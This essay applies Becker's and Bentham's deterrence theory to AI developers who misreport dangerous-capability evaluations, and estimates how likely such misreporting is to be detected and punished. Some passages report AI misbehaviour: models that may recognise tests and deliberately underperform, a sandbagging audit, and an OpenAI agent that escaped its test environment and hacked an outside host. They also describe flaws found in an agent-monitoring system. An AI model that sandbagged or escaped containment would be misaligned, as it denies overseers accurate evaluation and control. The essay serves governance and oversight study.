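# Deterring misreporting when detection is unlikely, from Becker's economics of crime to AI developers

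## What AI developers report about dangerous capabilities, and how a report can mislead

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, and publish the results themselves. Regulators, customers and the public rely on these reports because hardly anyone outside a company can repeat its tests under the same conditions, which also makes a misleading report hard to detect. Economists have studied since the 1960s how to deter offences that authorities seldom detect. Applying their theory to AI developers first requires knowing what the developers publish and what depends on it.

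A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the state of the art, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most of these tests resemble exams. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. In "capture the flag" exercises, it has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Other tests give it an AI research task, because a model that could do such work unaided could speed up the building of more dangerous ones. Scores depend heavily on elicitation,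 the effort testers put into getting the model to perform well through the prompts, software tools and number of attempts they give it.

Developers do much of this testing in-house, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. A few outside groups take part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their 2026 releases. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it relies on the companies for early access.

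Developers publish a model's test results and safety measures in a system card, which some companies call a "model card" or "model report". Anthropic also publishes a risk report, which covers its models together and rates the overall danger. A new one comes out every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

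The consequences of a test result depend on the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which results trigger which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

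So one company writes the rule, designs the test, scores it and reports the result. It can also rewrite the rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. It made the change publicly, but a reader who remembered only the words "below the threshold" would have missed it.

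### How a report can mislead

Weak elicitation is the easiest way to get a low score. Meta once concluded from its own tests that a model had no dangerous cyber abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the companies' safety work. Meta's conclusion turned out to be right, but its tests did not support it. On a subset of RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, where METR had obtained 0.51 (Anthropic noted that the two figures were not directly comparable). AI Lab Watch admits that it cherry-picked such cases, since the public record allows no systematic count, but they show how large the error can be. Only seven of the twelve frameworks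 that METR compared include an intention to avoid underestimating the model in testing.

The choice of which runs to count can change a score just as much. Google DeepMind first gave its model one attempt per task on its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. If a model solves a task with probability *s* on each independent attempt, it solves the task at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, which is about 65% when *s* is 10% and *n* is ten. The one-attempt and several-attempt scores are both accurate, but the second is a better guide to danger where a user can try repeatedly and recognise a success, as is often the case with code. It would be much more misleading for a developer to run a test ten times and publish only the lowest result, and an outsider would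 need the test logs to find out.

A developer can also test one version of a model and release another. If a company runs its biology tests in March, trains the model for two more months and releases it in May with the March scores, the figures in the system card are accurate but describe an earlier version. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. Safeguards can also make scores misleading. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, criticises developers that publish only the scores of models with safeguards switched on, since those scores understate what a user could do by defeating the safeguards.

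Something similar happened at Anthropic, though no test was at fault. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms. During that time, some 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, generated around 133 million exchanges with its models on those platforms. In February 2026, still unaware of the gap, Anthropic rated the risk "very low". In August it disclosed the gap and corrected February's rating to "low".

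Omission is harder to notice because nothing in the report is false. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported "generally higher performance" than the previous model on three simulated networks but gave no scores, although the previous model had already passed two of the three. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores with those of earlier Gemini models but left out the scores of human experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added the human scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the humans took the test in a harder format. Even so, readers could not have told from the original chart that the model was near expert level.

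Finally, a developer can word a conclusion more strongly than its data allow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, "none" of whom, it wrote, believed that the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 had at first answered otherwise. Anthropic went back to those five, but to nobody whose answer implied low risk, and reported that they had either had another threshold in mind or grown more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. The lowest probability on the form was "<50%" within three months, so an employee who put the chance at 45% counted as a no.

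METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied instead on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public account of the model automating a field. As with Meta, outsiders accepted the company's conclusion but not the way the company had reached it.

### Misreporting, error and disagreement

Misreporting means knowingly or recklessly publishing a materially misleading account of test results or safeguards. "Materially" limits the term to faults that could change a reader's decision, such as whether to buy the model or demand stronger safeguards. "Recklessly" covers a developer that suspects its account is wrong and publishes it without checking. None of the critics cited above claims to have shown that a company misreported in this sense.

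Honest error is common and falls outside the definition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 opens with a list of corrections, including one to a false statement about which puzzles from a reasoning benchmark were used to train the model. Going by Anthropic's account, the missing filters also look like an error, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, leaving the company with no record to alert it. A developer also cannot report what it has not noticed. Rep. Greg Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that an incident during the company's testing in April 2026 had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that the company began searching its records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

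Honest disagreement over method is also outside the definition. OpenAI gave its o3 model the virology test as ordinary multiple choice and found no gain over the older o1, with both scoring 59%. SecureBio later ran both models in the format it recommends, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores in the easier format had probably hit a ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI had published its result, so the gap is not good evidence that OpenAI misreported. Anthropic has also warned that scores shift with choices such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open, and even how the answer options are arranged, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

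The three cases can look identical from outside. Suppose a model scores 20% on a hacking test where more careful testers would have got 60%. The team may have run out of time, or it may sincerely believe that one attempt per task is the right measure. Or a manager may have told the team to stop improving the prompts once the score was safely under the threshold. The system card would contain the same table in each case, and the cases differ only in what people in the company knew, which they do not publish.

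Developers' reports also omit much of what would help outsiders judge them. Reed and colleagues checked three system cards from spring 2025, chosen partly for their detail, against the STREAM standard. None fully described its elicitation or stated concretely what result would have overturned the company's conclusion. Unless a company specifies what result would count as dangerous, no score can prove it wrong. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely lets outsiders see whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports also leave out the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the access they had to the model.

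The survey of Anthropic's staff illustrates this. Anyone could learn from the system card that five people had changed or clarified their answers. METR learned about the one who never directly answered because Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence. They corresponded under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review altogether, a right it did not use. A less forthcoming company would have left its reported "none" uncorrected.

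Sometimes a developer cannot tell whether its own report is accurate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that tests of whether models behave as intended are less reliable than they appear in system cards and risk reports, partly because a model may recognise a test and could deliberately underperform on it. A company can publish such a result in good faith and be badly wrong, and proving that it was honest will be no easier than proving that another company was dishonest.

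### What a misleading report can earn

A developer gains from misreporting mostly by saving time and money. If it understates a dangerous ability, it can release sooner, spend less on safeguards and keep features that a stricter regime would restrict. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, which relays reporting by the news site Axios. Some employees told Axios that they feared their leaders would put profit first.

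The gain from misreporting probably differs between models. A developer has no reason to understate a score that is far below the threshold, and a small understatement will not bring a score that is far above it under. The temptation is greatest when the honest score is just above the threshold, because a slightly weaker prompt or one fewer attempt can determine whether costly safeguards apply. Honest testers are also most likely to disagree about these cases.

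Developers can attract customers, investors and recruits by overstating what a model can do. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* reports that Google's published results made its PaLM language model look stronger than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, yet people who used both generally came to think PaLM was worse for most purposes. The article adds that such exaggeration need not be deliberate. A developer may be tempted to overstate some of a model's abilities and understate others, wanting high coding scores but low weapons scores. It can even profit from exaggerating a danger, since a model that is alarmingly good at breaking into computers appeals to buyers of security software. Most of what follows concerns understatement, because the public bears the harm from it.

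*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats selective disclosure as a general problem of any system that relies on companies to inform the public about themselves. Firms reporting their earnings and factories reporting their emissions face much the same temptation. What deters a developer from publishing a misleading report when probably nobody will catch it?

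## Becker's model: gain, chance of punishment and size of penalty

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in another way. On this view, offenders face different benefits and costs from other people but need not have different motives. Becker's analysis covered tax evasion and other white-collar crime, and the same reasoning applies to a company deciding what to publish about its AI model.

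Misreporting earns the developer a gain, G. With probability p, the developer suffers a legal penalty, F. That probability covers a whole chain of events: somebody has to examine the report, notice the problem and prove that the developer acted knowingly or recklessly, and a court or regulator then has to impose the penalty. On average, misreporting brings in G and costs p × F, the expected penalty. If the developer cares only about the average outcome, it will report honestly when

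G ≤ p × F

and misreport when the gain is larger. Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest penalty that deters, which is G ÷ p.

F is everything the developer loses through the punishment, including any gain a court makes it hand back. Handing back the gain is enough on its own to deter misreporting only if punishment is certain. Otherwise the developer sometimes keeps the gain and at worst returns it, so it profits on average.

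### A developer with $200 million to gain

An example with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple shows how large the penalty has to be. A developer's new model scores just above the threshold for costly safeguards. By publishing a misleading report, the developer can release the model earlier and skip some of the safeguards, which earns it an extra $200 million. The chance of punishment is 2%. To deter the developer, the penalty must reach $200 million ÷ 0.02, or $10 billion, fifty times the gain. A $1 billion fine would cost the developer only $20 million on average, a tenth of the gain.

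| Chance of punishment (p) | Smallest penalty that deters | Multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 billion | 100 |
| 2% | $10 billion | 50 |
| 10% | $2 billion | 10 |
| 50% | $400 million | 2 |

Small changes in p, or small errors in estimating it, matter most when p is small. A fall from 2% to 1% adds $10 billion to the necessary penalty, whereas a fall from 50% to 49% adds about $8 million. If a legislature sets the penalty at $10 billion because it believes p is 2%, but the true figure is 1%, the developer can expect to make $100 million by misreporting.

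### Bentham's rule

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham worked out the core of this nearly two centuries earlier. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, and that its size must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". In *The Rationale of Punishment*, he gave the example of a crime that brings in £10 when the offender has an even chance of escaping. A £10 punishment deters the offender only as much as a certain loss of £5, so the law has to raise it to £20, which is G ÷ p with p equal to one half.

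Punishment usually comes long after the profit, so Bentham held that it must also grow with the delay. Suppose that the $10 billion penalty arrives five years after the misleading report, and that the developer could earn 10% a year on the money. The penalty would then have to be about $16 billion to deter as much as an immediate penalty of $10 billion.

He also thought that the punishment for a habitual offence should cover the offender's earlier, undetected offences. His example was the counterfeiter, who would find his trade profitable if the court punished him only for the coin that led to his arrest. Whether this requires a penalty larger than G ÷ p depends on how detection works. If a developer publishes ten misleading reports and runs a separate 2% risk on each, a $10 billion penalty per report is enough. But if a single investigation would expose either all ten or none, and the court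 punishes only one, the developer gains $2 billion and faces an expected penalty of only $200 million. The penalty would have to be $100 billion to offset the gains.

Bentham's critics objected that people driven by passion do not calculate. He replied that everyone calculates to some degree, and that the desire for money is the passion that most leads people to do so. His reply fits a company with lawyers and a finance department better than it fits a pickpocket. It fits less well when a manager who is facing a deadline, and never thinks about penalties, tells a team to stop improving its prompts.

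### Why the largest fine looks cheapest

Bentham largely took the chance of punishment as given. Becker made it a choice, because a government can raise p by paying for more police, investigators and courts. He asked how much of this spending is worthwhile, or, as he put it, "how many offenses should be permitted". His answer was to minimise the total loss to society, which he wrote, in the notation used here, as

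L = D + C + b × p × F × O

O is the number of offences, D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain from them, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of the punishments, since p × O offenders each suffer F. The factor b converts the offender's loss into society's loss. It is above 1 for prison, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards. It is about 0 for a fine, because someone else receives what the offender pays.

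Because detection uses up resources and fines only move money around, a regulator can spend less and keep the expected penalty the same by raising the fine and inspecting less. If the developer faces a 2% chance of a $10 billion fine, the regulator can double the fine to $20 billion and halve its inspections, so that p falls to 1%. The expected penalty is still $200 million, so a developer that looks only at the average outcome will behave exactly as before, yet the regulator spends less. The regulator can then go to $40 billion and 0.5%, or to $200 billion and 0.1%, and save money each time.

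The government can keep saving money by raising the fine and lowering the chance of punishment until the fine equals the offender's whole wealth, W. The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the proof in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005). Suppose the best fine, F, were smaller than W, and the chance of punishment were p. The government could raise the fine to W and lower the chance of punishment to p × F ÷ W. The expected penalty would not change, so offenders would behave as before, but enforcement would cost less, so F cannot have been the best fine. For a developer worth $100 billion, the cheapest way to deter a $200 million gain is a $100 billion fine with a 0.2% chance of punishment.

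Becker wrote only that, for offenders who respond to the average outcome, society would do best to push p close to zero and raise the fine to match. According to Polinsky and Shavell, he put no formal ceiling on fines. Other economists concluded in 1979 that the fine should equal the offender's whole wealth. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had already taken the idea to its limit in *A note on optimum tax evasion* (1973). Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, quote his summary as "hang offenders with probability zero".

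Governments have followed similar logic without any theory. Becker noted that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries English-speaking countries punished convicted criminals harshly but caught few of them. He suspected that political pressure was the cause, because cutting policing saves money at once, while harsher sentences for the few who are caught have no obvious cost. A legislature may face the same temptation with AI developers, since writing a larger maximum fine into a statute costs far less than hiring people who can rerun a cyberattack evaluation.

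### Preventing the offence or charging for the harm

The $10 billion figure is based on the aim of stopping the developer from misreporting. Becker often had a different aim, which was to make offenders pay for the harm they do and let them decide whether to offend. If H is the harm to others, a fine of H ÷ p makes the expected penalty equal to H, so an offender goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the harm.

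He illustrated this with antitrust law. Economists disagreed about whether some agreements that restrain competition do more good than harm. If the government fined companies the amount of the harm, increased to account for the chance of escaping punishment, they would drop agreements whose harm to the public exceeded their profits and keep the rest. The public would receive compensation either way, and officials would not have to settle the debate first.

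The two aims can lead to very different penalties for misreporting. Suppose the developer's misleading report does an expected $1 billion of harm, again an invented figure. With p at 2%, a fine based on harm is $50 billion, five times what is needed to deter the developer. A developer that stood to gain $1.5 billion would still misreport, which in Becker's accounting is a net benefit to society of $500 million. If the harm is only $50 million, the fine drops to $2.5 billion and the expected penalty to $50 million, so even the developer with $200 million to gain would misreport.

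Polinsky and Shavell had shown in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (1984) that a government which weighs costs and benefits in this way should set the expected penalty below the full harm. If the fine is as high as possible and p is just high enough to make the expected penalty equal to a harm of $1 billion, a slight cut in p might lower the expected penalty to $990 million. Only developers with gains between those two figures would change their behaviour, and each of them would do at most $10 million more harm than it gains. A small enough cut in p therefore does almost no net damage, and it saves money on inspectors. The government should keep cutting until the next saving is no larger than the net harm from the extra offences. At that point some developers misreport even though the harm exceeds their gain, which Polinsky and Shavell call underdeterrence.

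Garoupa (2000), in *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, showed that if the highest possible fine is low, raising it can justify more spending on detection, so p need not be tiny whenever fines are limited. With a maximum fine of one penny, catching offenders would achieve nothing, and paying for inspectors would make no sense. As the maximum rises, each case they bring deters more. If potential gains are spread evenly, raising the maximum justifies more detection until the expected penalty reaches half the harm. In the example, a $1 billion maximum gives an expected penalty of $20 million, far below half of the $1 billion harm, so a legislature that raised the maximum should also hire more inspectors.

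The case for tolerating some offences depends on offenders whose gains come close to the harm they do. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote that when no offender gains that much, it may be best to deter everyone. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, studied such acts, including tax evasion and many common crimes. He showed that if fines had no limit, a government could deter everyone at negligible cost. Because fines are limited, catching enough offenders to deter those with the most to gain may cost more than it is worth.

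Misreporting about dangerous capabilities looks more like tax evasion than like a disputed business agreement. A developer that considers its own threshold too strict can say so and change it without misleading anyone, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons, so society loses little by ruling out misleading reports altogether. Some economists question whether an offender's gains should count as a benefit to society at all. Polinsky and Shavell note that leaving them out would favour stronger and possibly complete deterrence.

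The possibility of catastrophe strengthens the argument for prevention. Suppose the misleading report raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 billion, fifty times the gain, and a fine based on harm would be $500 billion. Few companies could pay that, and the money could not compensate people killed in the disaster. Becker accepted that when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, fines are not enough and must be supplemented by prison or other punishments.

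Prevention requires a smaller penalty, $10 billion in the example, and less knowledge. The regulator needs to know the most that a developer could gain, which it can estimate roughly from sales forecasts and the cost of safeguards. A fine based on harm depends on how much one report changes the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can reliably estimate. However, the regulator must still account for the developer with the most to gain. If one company stands to gain $1 billion, its penalty has to be $50 billion at the same p, and a flat $10 billion would not stop it.

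The timing of the penalty also matters. In their dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008), Polinsky and Shavell distinguish between punishing a dangerous act and punishing the harm that results. A government can fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, or it can wait for the tank to leak. The fine for the act can be smaller, because the expected harm from a substandard tank is less than the harm from an actual spill, and this helps when the company has limited assets. For the same reason, it makes more sense to penalise a misleading report when somebody discovers it than to wait for the disaster, when a fine equal to the harm would be $1 trillion.

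### What the argument assumes

The condition G ≤ p × F and the case for the largest fine both assume that the developer is risk neutral, meaning that it considers a 2% chance of losing $10 billion as bad as a certain loss of $200 million. A risk-averse company would fear the gamble more, so a smaller fine would deter it. The risk of an enormous fine also burdens risk-averse companies that offend anyway, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine may therefore be well below the maximum. Companies that like risk are harder to deter with rare, heavy penalties. Becker interpreted American data on seven serious crimes as a sign that offenders like risk, because they seemed to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence. A developer betting its survival on releasing before its rivals may behave similarly.

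People also misjudge small probabilities, which the standard theory of choice ignores. Dhami and al-Nowaihi replaced that theory with two others that fit experiments better, and found that Becker's conclusion still held in a model with no limit on penalties.

Real penalties do have a ceiling, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If the developer in the example were worth $5 billion, no fine could deter it unless p were at least 4%, and the threat of a $10 billion fine would have no more effect than the threat of a $5 billion one. Imposing a fine also costs the government money, so Polinsky and Shavell add that cost to H ÷ p, which makes little difference unless the legal battle is very expensive.

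The argument also assumes that honest developers never suffer the penalty, and that raising the fine does not change the chance of punishment. Becker doubted the second assumption, since judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe.

Finally, the developer has to know p, because it responds to the chance of punishment it believes in, whatever the true figure is. A developer that puts its chance at 0.5% will treat a $10 billion penalty as an expected cost of $50 million and will misreport. The government may be no better informed. Becker defined p as the share of all offences that end in conviction, and for seven serious crimes in the United States in 1960 he estimated that about 15% of known offences led to a guilty verdict. He warned that the figures contained a large error, even though most of those crimes have a victim who can call the police. A reader misled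 by a system card usually doesn't know it, so nobody can count the offences and work out what share are punished.

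## How likely a misleading report is to be caught and punished

A regulator that cannot measure p can still estimate each of the steps behind it: examining the report, noticing the problem, proving fault and imposing a penalty. In the running example, the chances of these steps are 50%, 20%, 40% and 50%, each on the assumption that the steps before it have succeeded. Multiplying them gives

p = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02

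Out of 100 misleading reports, outsiders examine 50 and notice the problem in 10. Authorities prove fault in four of those 10 and punish two. Examining every report would raise the probability of punishment, p, only from 2% to 4%, because examiners would still miss four out of five problems.

| Step | Chance now | p if the chance rises by 10 points | p if the step always succeeds | Smallest penalty that deters in that case |
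|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone examines the report | 50% | 2.4% | 4% | $5 billion |
| The examiner notices the problem | 20% | 3% | 10% | $2 billion |
| An authority proves fault | 40% | 2.5% | 5% | $4 billion |
| A court or regulator imposes a penalty | 50% | 2.4% | 4% | $5 billion |

Adding ten percentage points to one of these chances raises p most where the chance is lowest. Raising the chance of noticing a problem from 20% to 30% increases p by half, which cuts the necessary penalty from $10 billion to about $6.7 billion. Raising the chance of examination from 50% to 60% increases p by only a fifth.

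A regulator should spend money where it produces the largest proportional increase in one of these probabilities. Suppose $10 million would raise either the chance of examination from 50% to 60% or the chance of noticing a problem from 20% to 23%. Spending it on examination is better, because p would reach 2.4% instead of 2.3%.

Improvements at different steps multiply, so doubling the chances of both examination and noticing would raise p from 2% to 8%. But improving one step can worsen another. If a regulator examines twice as many reports with the same staff, and the staff notice half as many problems in each, p stays at 2%. Examiners who report every oddity will notice more problems, but they will prove a smaller share of their suspicions and accuse more honest developers.

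### What outsiders can check

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Companies' own rules leave them much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that outside stress-testing of safeguards appears to be optional under OpenAI's framework, which provides for it if the company decides a release warrants it and good testers are available. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who open their records to outsiders can influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work.

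An examiner can notice more about some claims than others. Outsiders can retest a released model within weeks, but they cannot test one that the company keeps to itself. They can rarely see how the company ran its own tests, including how many runs the testers made or how hard they tried.

Outsiders could check Meta's leaderboard result for Llama 4 Maverick, a model released in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Meta submitted a version optimised for conversational style to LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and released a substantially different one. Anyone could download the released model and compare the two, and accusations of benchmark manipulation followed.

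Outsiders now routinely retest released models. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), third parties produced 186 of the 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, runs a public tracker of many developers' models, including their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Gray Swan pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, but has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

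Retesting a model does not always show whether its developer misreported a score. About 95% of the GPT-5 results lacked at least one setting that another tester would need to reproduce them. Three organisations' published scores for the model on the same mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. When testers' scores differ this much, a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is weak evidence that the developer did anything wrong.

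Understated abilities are particularly hard to expose. To show that a developer's score was too low, an outsider has to get a higher one, usually with less access to the model than the company's own team. A lower score may only mean that the outsider tried less hard. The public version's safeguards may also hide what the model could do without them. Brundage and colleagues point out that some customers may receive versions with fewer guardrails, which limits what tests of public products can reveal. Even direct access to a model may not be enough. In a small exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that examiners could not reliably distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from those that did not.

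Outsiders may have to wait for an accident to learn about unreleased models. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment that the company had believed was isolated and reached the internet through a software vulnerability. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI in August that the company had failed to confirm that the environment was secure. Press coverage cited in their letter reported that unreleased models took part and that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agents had stayed inside the test environment, outsiders would have known only what OpenAI chose to publish about those models.

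A company's conduct during its own testing is even harder to check. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and OpenAI's role became public only on the day it announced the performance of its o3 model. Retesting o3 would not have revealed the arrangement.

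Outsiders can learn more if a company gives them access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards. They expected future reviews to be more transparent.

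Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, ranked by how much confidence each justifies. Only an audit at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

These differences have a large effect on p. Suppose outsiders examine 80% of claims about released models and notice half of the misleading ones they examine. If the chances of proof and punishment stay the same, p is 8%, and a $2.5 billion penalty deters the developer with $200 million to gain. For claims about internal testing, suppose outsiders examine 10% and notice 10% of the misleading ones they examine. Then p is 0.2%, and the penalty has to be $100 billion. A developer that intends to mislead will therefore prefer to mislead about its internal testing. Better retesting of released models may shift some misreporting to internal testing instead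 of preventing it.

### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

No one has measured how often misleading system cards are detected, but there is an estimated detection rate for corporate fraud, where undetected cases are just as hard to count. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this rate from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States and the auditor of the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, suspicion fell on all of Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies. These companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to uncover any existing fraud. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds.

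The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that both groups had committed fraud at the same rate before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients. If both assumptions hold, the normal detection rate is the share of other companies caught divided by the share of former Andersen clients caught.

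In an accounting restatement, a company corrects its past accounts for more than clerical errors. The published totals imply about 51 restatements among the former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 among the other companies (4.9%). The second rate is 34% of the first, so about two thirds of such misstatements would normally have stayed hidden.

The rate was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 47% for frauds alleged in shareholder lawsuits and 52% for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, issued an accounting enforcement release. The economists' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the restatements with the frauds that auditors exposed, because new auditors were most likely to find these. They also estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

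Both assumptions could be wrong, though the economists found no sign that Andersen had attracted more dishonest clients. On eight measures of fraud or likely manipulation, its clients looked no worse than other companies between 1998 and 2000. Between 2004 and 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had statistically similar rates of exposed misconduct. The assumption that every fraud came to light is less plausible, so the economists treat their figure as an upper bound. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds among former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be about 26%.

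The cases labeled "fraud" may also include unintentional misreporting. Companies settled the lawsuits out of court, so nobody proved intent, and a restatement need not involve intent. Some of the estimates rest on few cases, such as the one for frauds exposed by auditors, which is based on 21.

In the running example, outsiders examine and notice 10% of misleading reports. If they noticed 33%, the rate for corporate fraud, p would be about 6.6% and a penalty of about $3 billion would be enough. It is hard to say which rate better suits AI developers. Listed companies have outside auditors who work to common standards, and an investor who spots a fraud can profit by betting against the shares. System cards usually lack both protections. But there are only a few frontier developers, and many researchers, journalists and rivals read what they publish. Outsiders may well notice more than 33%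 of misleading claims about the abilities of released models, but they probably notice a much smaller share of those about internal testing.

Insiders may make detection somewhat more likely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that employees, journalists and industry regulators did more to expose known frauds at large American companies than investors, auditors and the SEC did.

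### Proving fault and imposing a penalty

A case can stall long after someone has noticed a possible problem. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own safety framework required against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

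OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently over extended periods), and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

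OpenAI based its conclusion about autonomy on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project replied that the company could not prove that the model lacked this ability, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. But showing that a claim is unproven does not show that the company knew or suspected it was false, which is much harder to prove when the rule is ambiguous and nobody can measure the ability directly. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

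Internal records offer a better chance of proving what a company knew. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they ignored internal safety warnings and concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). The complaint concerns harm to users rather than capability evaluations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that readers of its system card would never see.

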